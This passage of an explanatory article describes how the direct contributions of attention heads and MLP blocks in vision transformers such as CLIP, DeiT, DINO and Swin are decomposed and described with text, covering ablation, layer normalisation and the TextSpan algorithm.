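# Using text to identify what the components of vision transformers do, across training objectives

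## Vision transformers, their training objectives and their components

A vision transformer is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers that other programs use to sort photographs into categories, find similar pictures or match pictures to captions. Almost all of the computation happens in many small parts of two types, attention heads and MLP blocks. A fairly modest model has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. It would be useful to know which of these parts handle an image's colour, its shapes or the place it shows, and whether the answer depends on how the model was trained. For example, if a bird classifier's labels depend too much on the background of the photograph, an engineer who knew which parts encode backgrounds could remove those parts.

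A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means running the network on many examples, scoring each output with a formula called the loss, and adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The choice of loss is the training objective. Nobody assigns functions to particular parts of the network, so any specialisation among them is a by-product of the loss, the data and the architecture.

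### From patches to an image representation

The transformer was developed for language processing, where it operates on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible, using square patches of the image as tokens. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, and each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers for its red, green and blue values. A linear map, in which every output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, converts each patch into a vector of fixed length. The network then adds a learned position embedding to each vector, because the later layers would otherwise treat the patches as an unordered set.

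The model adds a class token to the 196 patch tokens. This token starts as the same learned vector for every image, does not correspond to any part of the image, and picks up information from the patches as it passes through the network. Its final state is the image representation, the vector that the model outputs for the image.

Two operations on vectors come up constantly. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results, so (3, 4) and (4, 3) have the dot product 12 + 12 = 24. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the two lengths:

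$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Both example vectors have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Much of what follows relies on the idea that a direction in such a space can represent something recognisable, such as stripes or a beach.

Between input and output the tokens pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the base-sized model. Each layer has an attention step, which contains several heads, and then an MLP block. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write layer $l$ as

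$$\hat{Z}^{l} = \mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1}) + Z^{l-1}, \qquad Z^{l} = \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l}) + \hat{Z}^{l}$$

where $Z$ holds all the token vectors side by side and MSA stands for multi-head self-attention. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vectors before each step.) The plus signs are the important part. Neither step overwrites the tokens; each computes something and adds it to what was already there. The running total is the residual stream, and because the image representation is the end of that total for the class token, one can write it as a sum with a term for each head and each MLP block.

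An attention head moves information between tokens. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, give a clear account of the mechanism. From each token the head computes three shorter vectors with learned linear maps: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with the keys of all tokens, divides by a constant, and applies the softmax function, which converts any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output for that token is the weighted sum of all the values:

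$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d}\right)V$$

Queries and keys determine which patches a head takes information from, and values determine what information it takes. In the base model, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers per token, and a final linear map turns these 12 × 64 numbers into a vector of length 768.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token separately. It uses a linear map to expand the token's vector to four times as many entries, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry, and uses a second linear map to return the vector to its original size.

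From here on, a component is one attention head or one MLP block. Dosovitskiy and colleagues defined a base model with 12 layers of 12 heads (144 in total), a large model with 24 layers of 16 heads (384) and a huge model with 32 layers of 16 heads (512). In a name such as ViT-B/16, "B" means base and "16" is the patch width in pixels.

### Three training objectives

Most research on vision transformers uses ImageNet for training, testing or both. The usual version has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. A larger version, called either ImageNet-21K or ImageNet-22K, has around 14 million images.

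**Supervised classification** trains the model to predict each image's label. A final linear layer computes one score per class from the image representation, softmax converts the scores to probabilities, and the loss is high when the correct class gets a low probability. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had needed far more images than ImageNet's 1.3 million to get the best results from their models, up to 303 million from a private Google collection. Touvron and colleagues kept the architecture but improved the training recipe to produce DeiT, whose base model reached 81.8% accuracy when trained on ImageNet alone. They also released a distilled variant, in which an extra token is trained to reproduce another network's predicted labels, so a claim about "DeiT" may concern a model with a second source of supervision.

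Swin and MaxViT have the same objective but a different architecture. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) restricts attention to windows of 7 by 7 patches and shifts the windows from one layer to the next so that information can cross their borders. Between stages, the network merges each 2-by-2 group of neighbouring patches. Swin has no class token and instead represents the image as the average of the final tokens, which Liu and colleagues found to be just as accurate. They trained versions on ImageNet and on the larger ImageNet-22K. *MaxViT* (Tu, Talebi and colleagues, 2022) departs further from the original design. Each block begins with a convolution (a small learned filter that slides across the image), followed by attention inside windows and then attention over a sparse grid that spans the whole image. Tu and colleagues also trained on ImageNet or on its larger version.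 These designs make it harder to list a model's components, because the merging and the convolutions have no counterpart in the plain vision transformer.

**Contrastive image-text training** replaces labels with captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of an image network and a text network trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Both networks output vectors in a shared space, called CLIP space. Training compares every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, which gives over a billion combinations. The loss falls when the cosine similarity between image and text vectors rises for true pairs and drops for mismatched ones. Most of the work on components uses later models of the same kind from the OpenCLIP project, trained on LAION-2B, a different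 and larger collection of image-text pairs.

**Self-supervised training** needs neither labels nor captions. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which trains on ImageNet's images without their labels. DINO cuts each image into two large crops and several small ones, and randomly distorts their colours and sharpness. A "student" network processes all the crops, while an identically designed "teacher" network processes only the large ones. Each outputs a probability distribution over unnamed categories with no assigned meaning, and the loss measures how far the student's distribution for one crop is from the teacher's for another. The loss is used to update only the student, and the teacher's parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's. The networks could reduce the loss by giving the same output for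 every image, so DINO centres and sharpens the teacher's output to prevent this. DINO has a class token, but trains it without labels.

According to the review *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), DINOv2 is the direct successor of DINO and was trained on LVD-142M, a collection of 142 million images. Masked autoencoders are also self-supervised, but their training hides a large share of the image patches, and the loss is the error in the pixels that the network fills in. The original masked autoencoders were trained on ImageNet without labels.

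There are reasons to expect these objectives to lead models to encode different information. ImageNet has a single label for all traffic and street signs, and Radford and colleagues suspected that such labels encourage a supervised model to discard differences between signs. A caption, by contrast, may well mention a colour or a city. DINO's loss rewards matching outputs for crops whose colours have been jittered, so exact colour should be less useful to encode. These are guesses about what training favours, and they don't yet show what individual components do.

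Objective and data also vary together, which makes any comparison harder to interpret. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, compared six models:

| Model | Training objective | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | contrastive image-text | subset of LAION-2B |
| DeiT (ViT-B/16) | supervised classification | ImageNet with labels |
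| Swin Base | supervised classification | ImageNet with labels |
| MaxViT Small | supervised classification | ImageNet with labels |
| DINO (ViT-B/16) | self-supervised | ImageNet without labels |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14) | self-supervised | LVD-142M |

Only DeiT and DINO share an architecture and a set of training images while differing in objective, and even they differ in how the images are cropped and distorted. If a component of CLIP behaves unlike anything in DeiT, the cause might be the contrastive loss, the captions, or the far more varied images. Radford and colleagues faced the same problem when they found CLIP unusually robust to new kinds of images, and they did not attribute this to language supervision alone.

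### Reading the output and removing a component

CLIP can classify images into categories for which it has had no specific training, which is called zero-shot classification. To sort pictures into dogs and cats, one puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", runs the sentences through the text encoder, and picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image representation. The best model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way. The wording of the text affects accuracy. For example, ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, and the word alone cannot distinguish them. Using templates and averaging over 80 of them together added almost 5 percentage points. Phrases that describe a component can be sensitive to wording in the same way.

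Researchers usually test models without a text encoder by training a linear classifier on frozen features. They keep the network's parameters fixed, compute image representations for a labelled dataset, and learn only one weight vector per class. The score for a class is the dot product of its weight vector with the image representation. Caron and colleagues report 78.2% on ImageNet for DINO with ViT-B/16. Radford and colleagues preferred a linear classifier to retraining the whole network because retraining can compensate for what the original training failed to capture, which hides the failure. For CLIP, the linear classifier raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4%. A successful classifier shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the image representation, but not that the model's own output depended on that information.

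Ablation tests more directly whether a component matters, by removing its contribution and measuring how much performance falls. Mean ablation replaces the component's contribution to each image's representation with its average contribution over a dataset. Because the component then adds the same vector to every image, it can no longer help distinguish between them. Setting the contribution to zero would be cruder, since it would also remove whatever the component adds to all images alike. Gandelsman and colleagues averaged over ImageNet's validation images and measured the fall in zero-shot accuracy. Balasubramanian and colleagues also used ImageNet accuracy for their six models. This measure can miss components that matter for other tasks. For example, removing a component that encodes the time of day could have little effect on accuracy at naming objects.

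Accuracy figures don't provide a description in words of what a component encodes. CLIP has an advantage over the other models in finding one, because its text encoder converts any phrase into a vector in CLIP space. CLIP is trained so that the cosine between this vector and an image representation measures how well the phrase matches the image. One can therefore compare a component's contribution with the direction for a phrase such as "a striped pattern".

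Like CLIP's text vectors, the final-layer weight vectors of DeiT, Swin and MaxViT are directions with names. Each class has only one, though, and ImageNet's classes are things such as "Samoyed" and "medicine cabinet", with no entry for "red" or "striped". DINO's output categories have no names, and a masked autoencoder learns to output pixels. CLIP's text vectors cannot be compared directly with DINO's image representation, because the two models were trained separately and the same list of numbers can represent unrelated things in their two spaces. Describing these models' components in words requires first learning an alignment map that carries their contributions into CLIP space.

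## The direct contribution of a component to the image representation

The image representation is a sum with a term for each component, so one can compute and examine each term separately. Gandelsman and colleagues did this for CLIP.

### Unrolling the residual stream

The class token enters the first layer as a vector $z$. The attention step adds a vector $a_1$ and the MLP block adds $m_1$, which gives $z + a_1 + m_1$. The second layer adds $a_2$ and $m_2$ to that total, and so on. CLIP then multiplies the final total by a learned matrix $P$, the output projection, which carries it into CLIP space. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so for a model with $L$ layers

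$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P\,[Z^0]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat{Z}^l)]_{\text{cls}}$$

where $M_{\text{image}}(I)$ is the representation of image $I$ and the subscript "cls" picks out the class token. The first term is the same for every image, because the class token starts from the same learned vector. Every other term is the direct contribution of one attention step or one MLP block.

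Each vector in the equation counts as the direct contribution of the component that added it. For example, the second layer's attention step computes $a_2$ from tokens that already include the first layer's additions, but all of $a_2$ counts as the second layer's direct contribution.

### Splitting attention into heads and tokens

The output of an attention step is itself a sum over its heads, although the usual implementation doesn't compute it that way. In the base model, software joins the 12 heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one output matrix. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) gives an equivalent form for CLIP, which splits the matrix into 12 blocks, multiplies each head's 64 numbers by its own block, and adds the 12 results. The output is the same, but each head now has a separate term in the sum.

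A head's output for the class token is in turn a weighted sum over tokens. Let $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ be the attention weight that head $h$ of layer $l$ gives to token $i$, and let $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ be the product of the head's value map and its slab of the output matrix. Then

$$[\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

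Token 0 is the class token and the other $N$ are image patches. For ViT-B/16 this gives 12 × 12 × 197 = 28,368 vectors $c_{i,l,h}$ per image, all of them in CLIP space. Adding them over the tokens gives the direct contribution of each head:

$$c_{\text{head}}^{l,h} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} c_{i,l,h}$$

(Adding over layers and heads instead gives one vector per token, which can serve as a heatmap of the image.)

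The attention weights come from a softmax, which is nonlinear, and the decomposition takes them as given. It therefore describes what a head added to the class token, but not why the head attended to particular patches.

Since the contributions lie in CLIP space, the similarity between an image and a phrase splits up in the same way. Suppose a model has three components, A, B and C, and a two-dimensional output space in which one phrase has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0, 1):

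| Component | Direct contribution | Dot product with (1, 0) | Dot product with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sum | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The sum and both text directions have length 1, so the dot products in the last row are also cosine similarities. The image's similarity to the first phrase is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8, most of which comes from A. Its similarity to the second phrase comes mainly from B.

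Even if a component contributes a large share of one image's representation, it may not carry information, since C, for example, might add the same (0.1, 0) to every image. Most of the tests are therefore based on how a contribution varies across a dataset.

### Layer normalisation

The equations so far leave out layer normalisation, and many implementations of CLIP apply one just before the output projection. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another:

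$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma * \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta = \left[\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\right] * x \;-\; \left[\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} - \beta\right]$$

Here $*$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned vectors, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The difficulty is that $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, and therefore on every component.

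Gandelsman and colleagues run the image through the model, record $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and then treat them as constants for that image. The first bracket becomes a fixed rescaling, which they merge into $P$. The second becomes a fixed vector, which they divide equally among all the terms $c_{i,l,h}$. The other normalisations, at the input of each attention step and MLP block, need almost no treatment because the decomposition covers only the outputs of these components.

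In the intact model, the contributions add up exactly to the image representation. Fixing $\sigma$ causes an error only when estimating the effect of removing a component, because actually removing it would change $\sigma$. The toy model shows this error if its last step rescales the total to length 1, as a rough stand-in for layer normalisation. Removing A leaves (0.2, 0.5). With the original scale, similarity to the first phrase falls from 0.8 to 0.2, a loss of 0.6. But (0.2, 0.5) has a length of only 0.54, so the last step would stretch it to (0.37, 0.93), and the actual loss would be 0.43. The rescaling enlarges the remaining contributions, which offsets part of the loss.

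Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error in language models, where the corresponding calculation splits up the score (the logit) of the next word. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they compared each attention head's contribution in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model, when the normalisation scale was held fixed with the change in the score when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputed the normalisation. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect. In a version of the model they fine-tuned to have no layer normalisation, the difference was zero.

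Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, explain why the scale tends to shrink. Components often push in similar directions, so removing one usually shortens their sum. They took the 2% of words on which one head in the language model Pythia-160M had the largest direct effect, and found that mean-ablating the head reduced the scale on 98.75% of them. They estimate that this passive rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of the compensation after a head is removed.

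These figures probably overstate the problem for CLIP's zero-shot labels. A change in $\sigma$ multiplies the image's similarity to every phrase by the same factor, and cosine similarity ignores the length of the image representation. In the toy model without A, the second phrase scores higher than the first both before this scaling (0.5 to 0.2) and after it (0.93 to 0.37). A change in $\sigma$ can affect which phrase scores highest only through $\beta$, which isn't divided by $\sigma$. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so it can be done exactly for each component. But this argument rests only on the formula and doesn't cover the many normalisations inside the network, whose scales also change when a component is actually removed from the computation.

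### Which components matter directly in CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms in the sum CLIP's classifications depend on. They applied mean ablation to chosen direct contributions in three OpenCLIP models and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet again. They replaced these contributions only in the final sum, so later components still received the original outputs and every indirect path stayed intact.

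| Model | Intact | All MLP blocks averaged | Class token's contribution averaged | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLP blocks with their averages lowers accuracy by 3.2 percentage points in the base model, 1.1 in the large one and 1.7 in the huge one. The fourth column covers the terms with $i = 0$, in which heads take information from the class token. These also matter little, so nearly all the useful direct contribution comes from heads that attend to image patches.

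They then averaged away the attention layers cumulatively, starting from the first. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, and then it fell steeply. In ViT-L/14, the 64 heads in those layers, 16 per layer, supply most of what distinguishes one image's representation from another's. Later work on describing CLIP's heads concentrates on them. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models trained on ImageNet lose accuracy more gradually as one averages away their layers.

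MLP blocks can do more than the table shows. A block can add a long vector to the class token and still have no effect in this test if the vector is nearly the same for every image, which is how a later paper by the same authors describes CLIP's MLP contributions. MLP blocks also change the patch tokens, from which the late heads take their information, and a block's direct contribution doesn't include those changes.

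### Automating the decomposition for other architectures

The derivation above relies on the plain vision transformer having a single class token that goes through every layer and that each component adds to directly. DeiT and DINO share this design, but Swin and MaxViT do not.

Swin averages its final tokens, so a head's contribution is spread over every token it adds to. Because attention is windowed, the software also has to regroup the tokens into windows and put them back in every layer. Patch merging applies a linear map to the residual stream between stages, so the output of a head in an early stage has to go through every later merging before it can be compared with the final representation. The algebra could be worked out by hand for Swin, and then again for MaxViT, but this would be slow and easy to get wrong.

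Balasubramanian and colleagues automated the job with an algorithm called RepDecompose. When a neural network runs, the software can record every operation and its inputs in a computation graph. RepDecompose starts at the node that outputs the image representation and walks backwards through this graph. At each node it returns a list of vectors that add up to the node's value, and the rule it follows depends on the operation:

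- At an addition, it decomposes both inputs and joins the two lists.
- At a linear operation with one input, such as a matrix multiplication or patch merging, it decomposes the input and applies the operation to each item in the list. If the operation also adds a constant, each of the $n$ items receives $1/n$ of it.
- Where a linear operation sums over heads or tokens, it keeps the summands as separate items.
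- At a non-linear operation, it stops and returns the node's value as a single item.

The decomposition has to stop at non-linear nodes because the outputs for the separate pieces generally don't sum to the output for the whole. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero gives 0 when applied to 2 + (−3) = −1. Applied to 2 and −3 separately, it gives 2 and 0, which add up to 2. No general rule divides the true output of 0 between the two inputs.

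In DeiT, the walk first reaches the final layer normalisation and treats it as linear, with the mean and standard deviation fixed as before. It then reaches the addition that joined the last MLP block's output to the residual stream. Along the MLP branch, it goes back through the block's second linear map and stops at the non-linear function, so the whole block yields one vector. Along the other branch, it reaches the addition that joined the attention output to the stream, then goes back through the output matrix to where the heads' outputs were concatenated. The concatenated vector equals a sum of one vector per head, each with that head's output in its original positions and zeros elsewhere, so the heads stay separate. The walk then follows the residual stream back to the previous layer and repeats the same steps.

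Balasubramanian and colleagues cut the graph at the input of each component so that the algorithm returns only direct contributions. Without the cut, the walk would continue through a head's value map into the earlier components that supplied the head's input, and the algorithm could also return higher-order terms, such as the contribution of one component by way of another. The researchers left these terms for future work, but considered them essential for a complete picture of how a model works.

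They also limited how many components they named. For DeiT, DINO and DINOv2 they decomposed the last 10 layers, counting each attention step and each MLP block as a layer. Five attention layers of 12 heads and five MLP blocks make 5 × 12 + 5 = 65 components. They combined the remaining 84 heads, seven MLP blocks and the starting token into a single vector, so the sum is still complete. For Swin they decomposed 12 layers into 134 components, and for MaxViT 20 layers into 156. They left MaxViT's convolutional blocks whole, although some of these might be divisible too. Claims about "the components" of these models therefore refer to their later layers.

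### What direct contributions leave out

A component's direct contribution omits its indirect effect, which is its influence on later components. In a base-sized model, the output of a first-layer head can influence 132 later heads and 12 MLP blocks. The CLIP ablations suggest that the omitted effect is large. Twenty of ViT-L/14's 24 attention layers and all of its MLP blocks have little direct effect on accuracy, yet they make up most of the network, and the last four attention layers depend on what they compute.

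*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), a study of language models, attributes the error of a direct score to three sources. The first is the rescaling by layer normalisation. The second is later attention heads, which may amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote. Cancellation can even reverse the sign of the earlier head's true effect. The third, and the worst for early heads, is the MLP blocks between the head and the output. Some information becomes useful for the output only after a later MLP block transforms it, and a linear comparison with the output cannot detect it before then. A learned linear correction could in principle handle the first two sources but not the third.

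The obvious alternative is to remove a component, run the later layers on the altered input, and measure how the output changes. This measures direct and indirect effects together, but later components may compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. For example, Rushing and Nanda describe a head that adds 0.5 directly to the score of the correct word. If removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of language models. The amount varied greatly from word to word, even for a single head, and sometimes exceeded the original effect. A small drop after removing a component can therefore mean either that it was unimportant or that later components compensated for its loss.

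### Second-order effects of neurons in CLIP

An analysis can also take a middle course between the direct contribution and the total effect by following only one kind of indirect path. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) does this for neurons. A neuron here is a single entry in the expanded vector inside an MLP block, after the non-linear function. If neuron $n$ in layer $l$ has the activation $p_i^{l,n}(I)$ on token $i$, it adds that number times a fixed vector $w^{l,n}$ to the token. The neuron's direct effect on the output is negligible, but later heads move information from the patch tokens to the class token, including what the neuron added.

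The second-order effect counts only the paths that run from the neuron through one later attention head and then straight to the output:

$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l' > l}\,\sum_{h} s_{l',h}(I)\; d_{l',h}, \qquad s_{l',h}(I) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i^{l',h}\, p_i^{l,n}(I), \qquad d_{l',h} = P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\, w^{l,n}$$

The outer sum runs over every head $h$ of every later layer $l'$. The number $s_{l',h}(I)$ depends on the image: for each token, one multiplies the neuron's activation by the attention that the later head gives to that token, and then adds up the results. The vector $d_{l',h}$ lies in CLIP space and is the same for every image, because it depends only on the model's parameters. (The full version also includes the layer normalisations, handled as described earlier.)

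The main experiments used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP, which has 12 layers. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in a layer with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet training images, then measured zero-shot accuracy on the validation set.

The effects are concentrated in moderately late layers, with accuracy falling most for layers 8 to 10. The attention layers with the largest direct effects in this model are 9 to 11, so the important neurons are just before the heads that carry their output to the class token.

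Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for less than 2% of images. Replacing the effect with its average barely changed accuracy when done for all the other images, but reduced it substantially when done for just the 100 images where the effect was largest.

**The effect is roughly rank one.** For a given neuron, $\phi_n^l(I)$ points in nearly the same direction whatever the image, and only its size changes. The approximation is

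$$\phi_n^l(I) \approx x_n^l(I)\, r_n^l + b_n^l$$

with a fixed direction $r_n^l$, a fixed offset $b_n^l$ and one number $x_n^l(I)$ for each image. Replacing every neuron's effect in a layer with this approximation had a negligible cost in accuracy.

A comparison with the total effect, for the neurons of layer 9, shows what is gained by following one kind of path:

| What the ablation averages away | Accuracy afterwards | Variance along the main direction |
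|---|---|---|
| Second-order effects only | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| The neurons' activations, with later layers recomputed | 52.3% | 11.0% |

Removing the neurons outright cuts off more paths than editing the final sum, yet it causes a smaller drop in performance. The 2024 paper attributes this to self-repair, in which later layers respond to the missing outputs. They can't respond to an edit made to the final sum, so the edited sum is one the network would never produce by itself, which may explain part of the larger drop.

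The variance column shows that a single direction captures just under half of the variance in the second-order effects. "Roughly rank one" is therefore accurate for the part of these effects that zero-shot classification uses, but less accurate for the full vectors.

The same pattern held on a second set of test images (ImageNet-R) and in a larger model, a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION data. In that model, the biggest drop was smaller and the effects were spread over more layers.

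This partly answers the objection that direct contributions miss most of the computation. It shows that the MLP blocks have a considerable effect through later attention, and that the same additive method can measure it. But Gandelsman and colleagues followed neurons only through the values of later heads. They did not analyse how a neuron can change which patches a later head attends to, by altering its queries and keys, or how it can switch neurons in later MLP blocks on or off.

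### Tracing longer paths

More recent work tries to follow longer chains of influence. A common approach replaces each MLP block with a transcoder, a wide network trained to give the same output from the same input while keeping only a few of its units active at a time. These units are often called features, in a different sense from image properties such as colour. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model that takes both images and text. If the attention weights and normalisation scales are also fixed at their values for a given input, the whole network becomes linear around that input, and one can calculate how much any unit adds to any later unit or to the output. The direct decomposition also relies on fixing values in this way. This method extends the idea to every path, so it has the same weakness when part of the network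 is removed.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces connections between learned units in a standard vision transformer, DINOv2 and CLIP. In all three, units that respond to lines at different angles combine into curve detectors, and simple position detectors combine into more complex ones. In one example, a unit for the bottom of the image and a unit for objects, both in layer 3, feed a unit in layer 4 that responds to background at the bottom. The object unit depends on a colour unit in layer 2. In CLIP, layers this early have almost no direct effect on the output, so an analysis of direct contributions alone would miss such connections.

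In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for CLIP and DINO image encoders to study how the models recognise abstract ideas in icons. They used 269,610 icons for 1,355 concepts, such as "angry". For each icon, they worked backwards from the concept's score and kept the connections that raised it. Colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, followed by object-like units such as fire or a face, and then the abstract concept. The models processed icons containing written words through a separate route. Interventions on the intermediate units confirmed that they influence the result.

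These chains rest on more assumptions than the direct sum does. A transcoder only approximates the MLP block it replaces, whereas the direct contributions add up exactly. Ding and colleagues also treat layer normalisation as plain scaling and name their units by matching activations to labels from a language model. Each node in their circuits is one of many transcoder units in a layer, so their results do not give the indirect effect of a particular attention head. By contrast, one can compute the direct contribution of every head in all of these architectures. It supports claims about what a head adds to the output, but not about where in the network that information was first computed.

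## Describing an attention head with text

In ViT-L/14, a head's direct contribution to an image's representation is a vector of 768 numbers in CLIP space, where every phrase also has a direction. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore describe each head with a short list of phrases. An algorithm called TextSpan picks the phrases from a fixed list of candidates, the description pool.

### What TextSpan maximises

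One could simply take the phrases with the highest average dot product with the head's output, but that would favour whatever the head adds to all images alike. TextSpan instead tries to explain how the output varies between images. Let $c_1, \dots, c_K$ be a head's contributions for $K$ images and $c_{\text{avg}}$ their average. The variance explained by a set of phrases $\mathcal{T}$ is

$$V_{\text{explained}}(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\| \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\text{avg}}) \right\|_2^2$$

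The span of $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of all weighted sums of its phrase vectors, and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ replaces a vector with the nearest point in that span. If the span contains every direction in which the head's output varies, the projection preserves all of that variation and $V_{\text{explained}}$ equals the total variance.

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives an exact solution to this problem when the directions can be anything, but no such solution exists when each direction must belong to a phrase in the pool. There are also too many sets of phrases to try them all, so TextSpan works greedily, choosing one phrase at a time.

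### The algorithm step by step

TextSpan starts with a matrix $C$, whose rows are the head's contributions for the $K$ images, and a matrix $R$, whose rows are the text vectors of the $M$ phrases in the pool. It first projects each text vector onto the span of the head's outputs, which discards any part of the phrase that the head cannot express. It then repeats these steps until it has $m$ phrases:

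1. Compute $D = RC^{\top}$, the table of dot products between every phrase and every head output.
2. Find the row of $D$ with the largest variance across images, and add that phrase to the list. Call its vector $r$.
3. Subtract from each head output the part that lies along $r$, so that $c$ becomes $c - \frac{\langle c, r\rangle}{\|r\|^2}\, r$. Add the subtracted part to a running reconstruction of the output.
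4. Subtract the part along $r$ from every phrase vector in the same way.

Suppose a head's outputs for four images are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the pool contains "red", "crimson" and "round":

| Phrase | Vector | Variance, round 1 | Vector after removing "red" | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| crimson | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.46 | (0, 0.6) | 0.18 |
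| round | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |

The dot products of "red" with the four outputs are 2, −2, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0 and their variance is (4 + 4)/4 = 2, so "red" is selected first. Removing its direction leaves the outputs (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and "round" is selected second. Ranking the phrases by their original variance would have put "crimson" second, giving the list two words for the same colour.

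The example also shows that the algorithm can choose between phrases that the formula scores equally. What remains of "crimson" points in exactly the same direction as "round", so either phrase would complete the plane and bring $V_{\text{explained}}$ to its maximum of 2.5. TextSpan picks "round" because it doesn't rescale the remainders to length 1, and the remainder of "crimson" is short. This is sensible, since calling the vertical direction "crimson" would be misleading. But the same problem can arise further down a real list. The thirtieth phrase stands for what is left of its vector after 29 other directions have been removed, and this may no longer match the ordinary meaning of the words.

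Variance also does not depend on sign, so the output (−2, 0) counts towards "red" as much as (2, 0) does, although it points the opposite way. Each phrase on the list therefore describes an axis along which the head's outputs vary, and it is necessary to look at the images to see what lies at each end.

### How much the phrases retain

Gandelsman and colleagues applied TextSpan to the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14, which make most of the useful direct contribution. To build the pool of descriptions, they asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short, generic descriptions of images, each covering one property. They then asked for more examples of patterns they had noticed in the first results, such as colours and letters, which brought the pool to 3,498 sentences.

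For the test, they replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto that head's own phrases, and replaced everything else, including the MLP blocks and all earlier attention layers, with its average. With 60 phrases per head, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Some of this loss comes from averaging the MLP blocks rather than from the phrases.

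This result is less impressive than it appears. According to *From Weights to Concepts*, each head's output matrix in this model has rank 64, so the head's contributions can vary in only about 64 of the 768 dimensions. Sixty independent directions within that space would retain most of the variation regardless of the text used to name them.

A comparison between pools at smaller list sizes is more informative. Gandelsman and colleagues tried lists of 10 to 60 entries with three other pools:

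- the 3,498 most common English words, according to a Google corpus;
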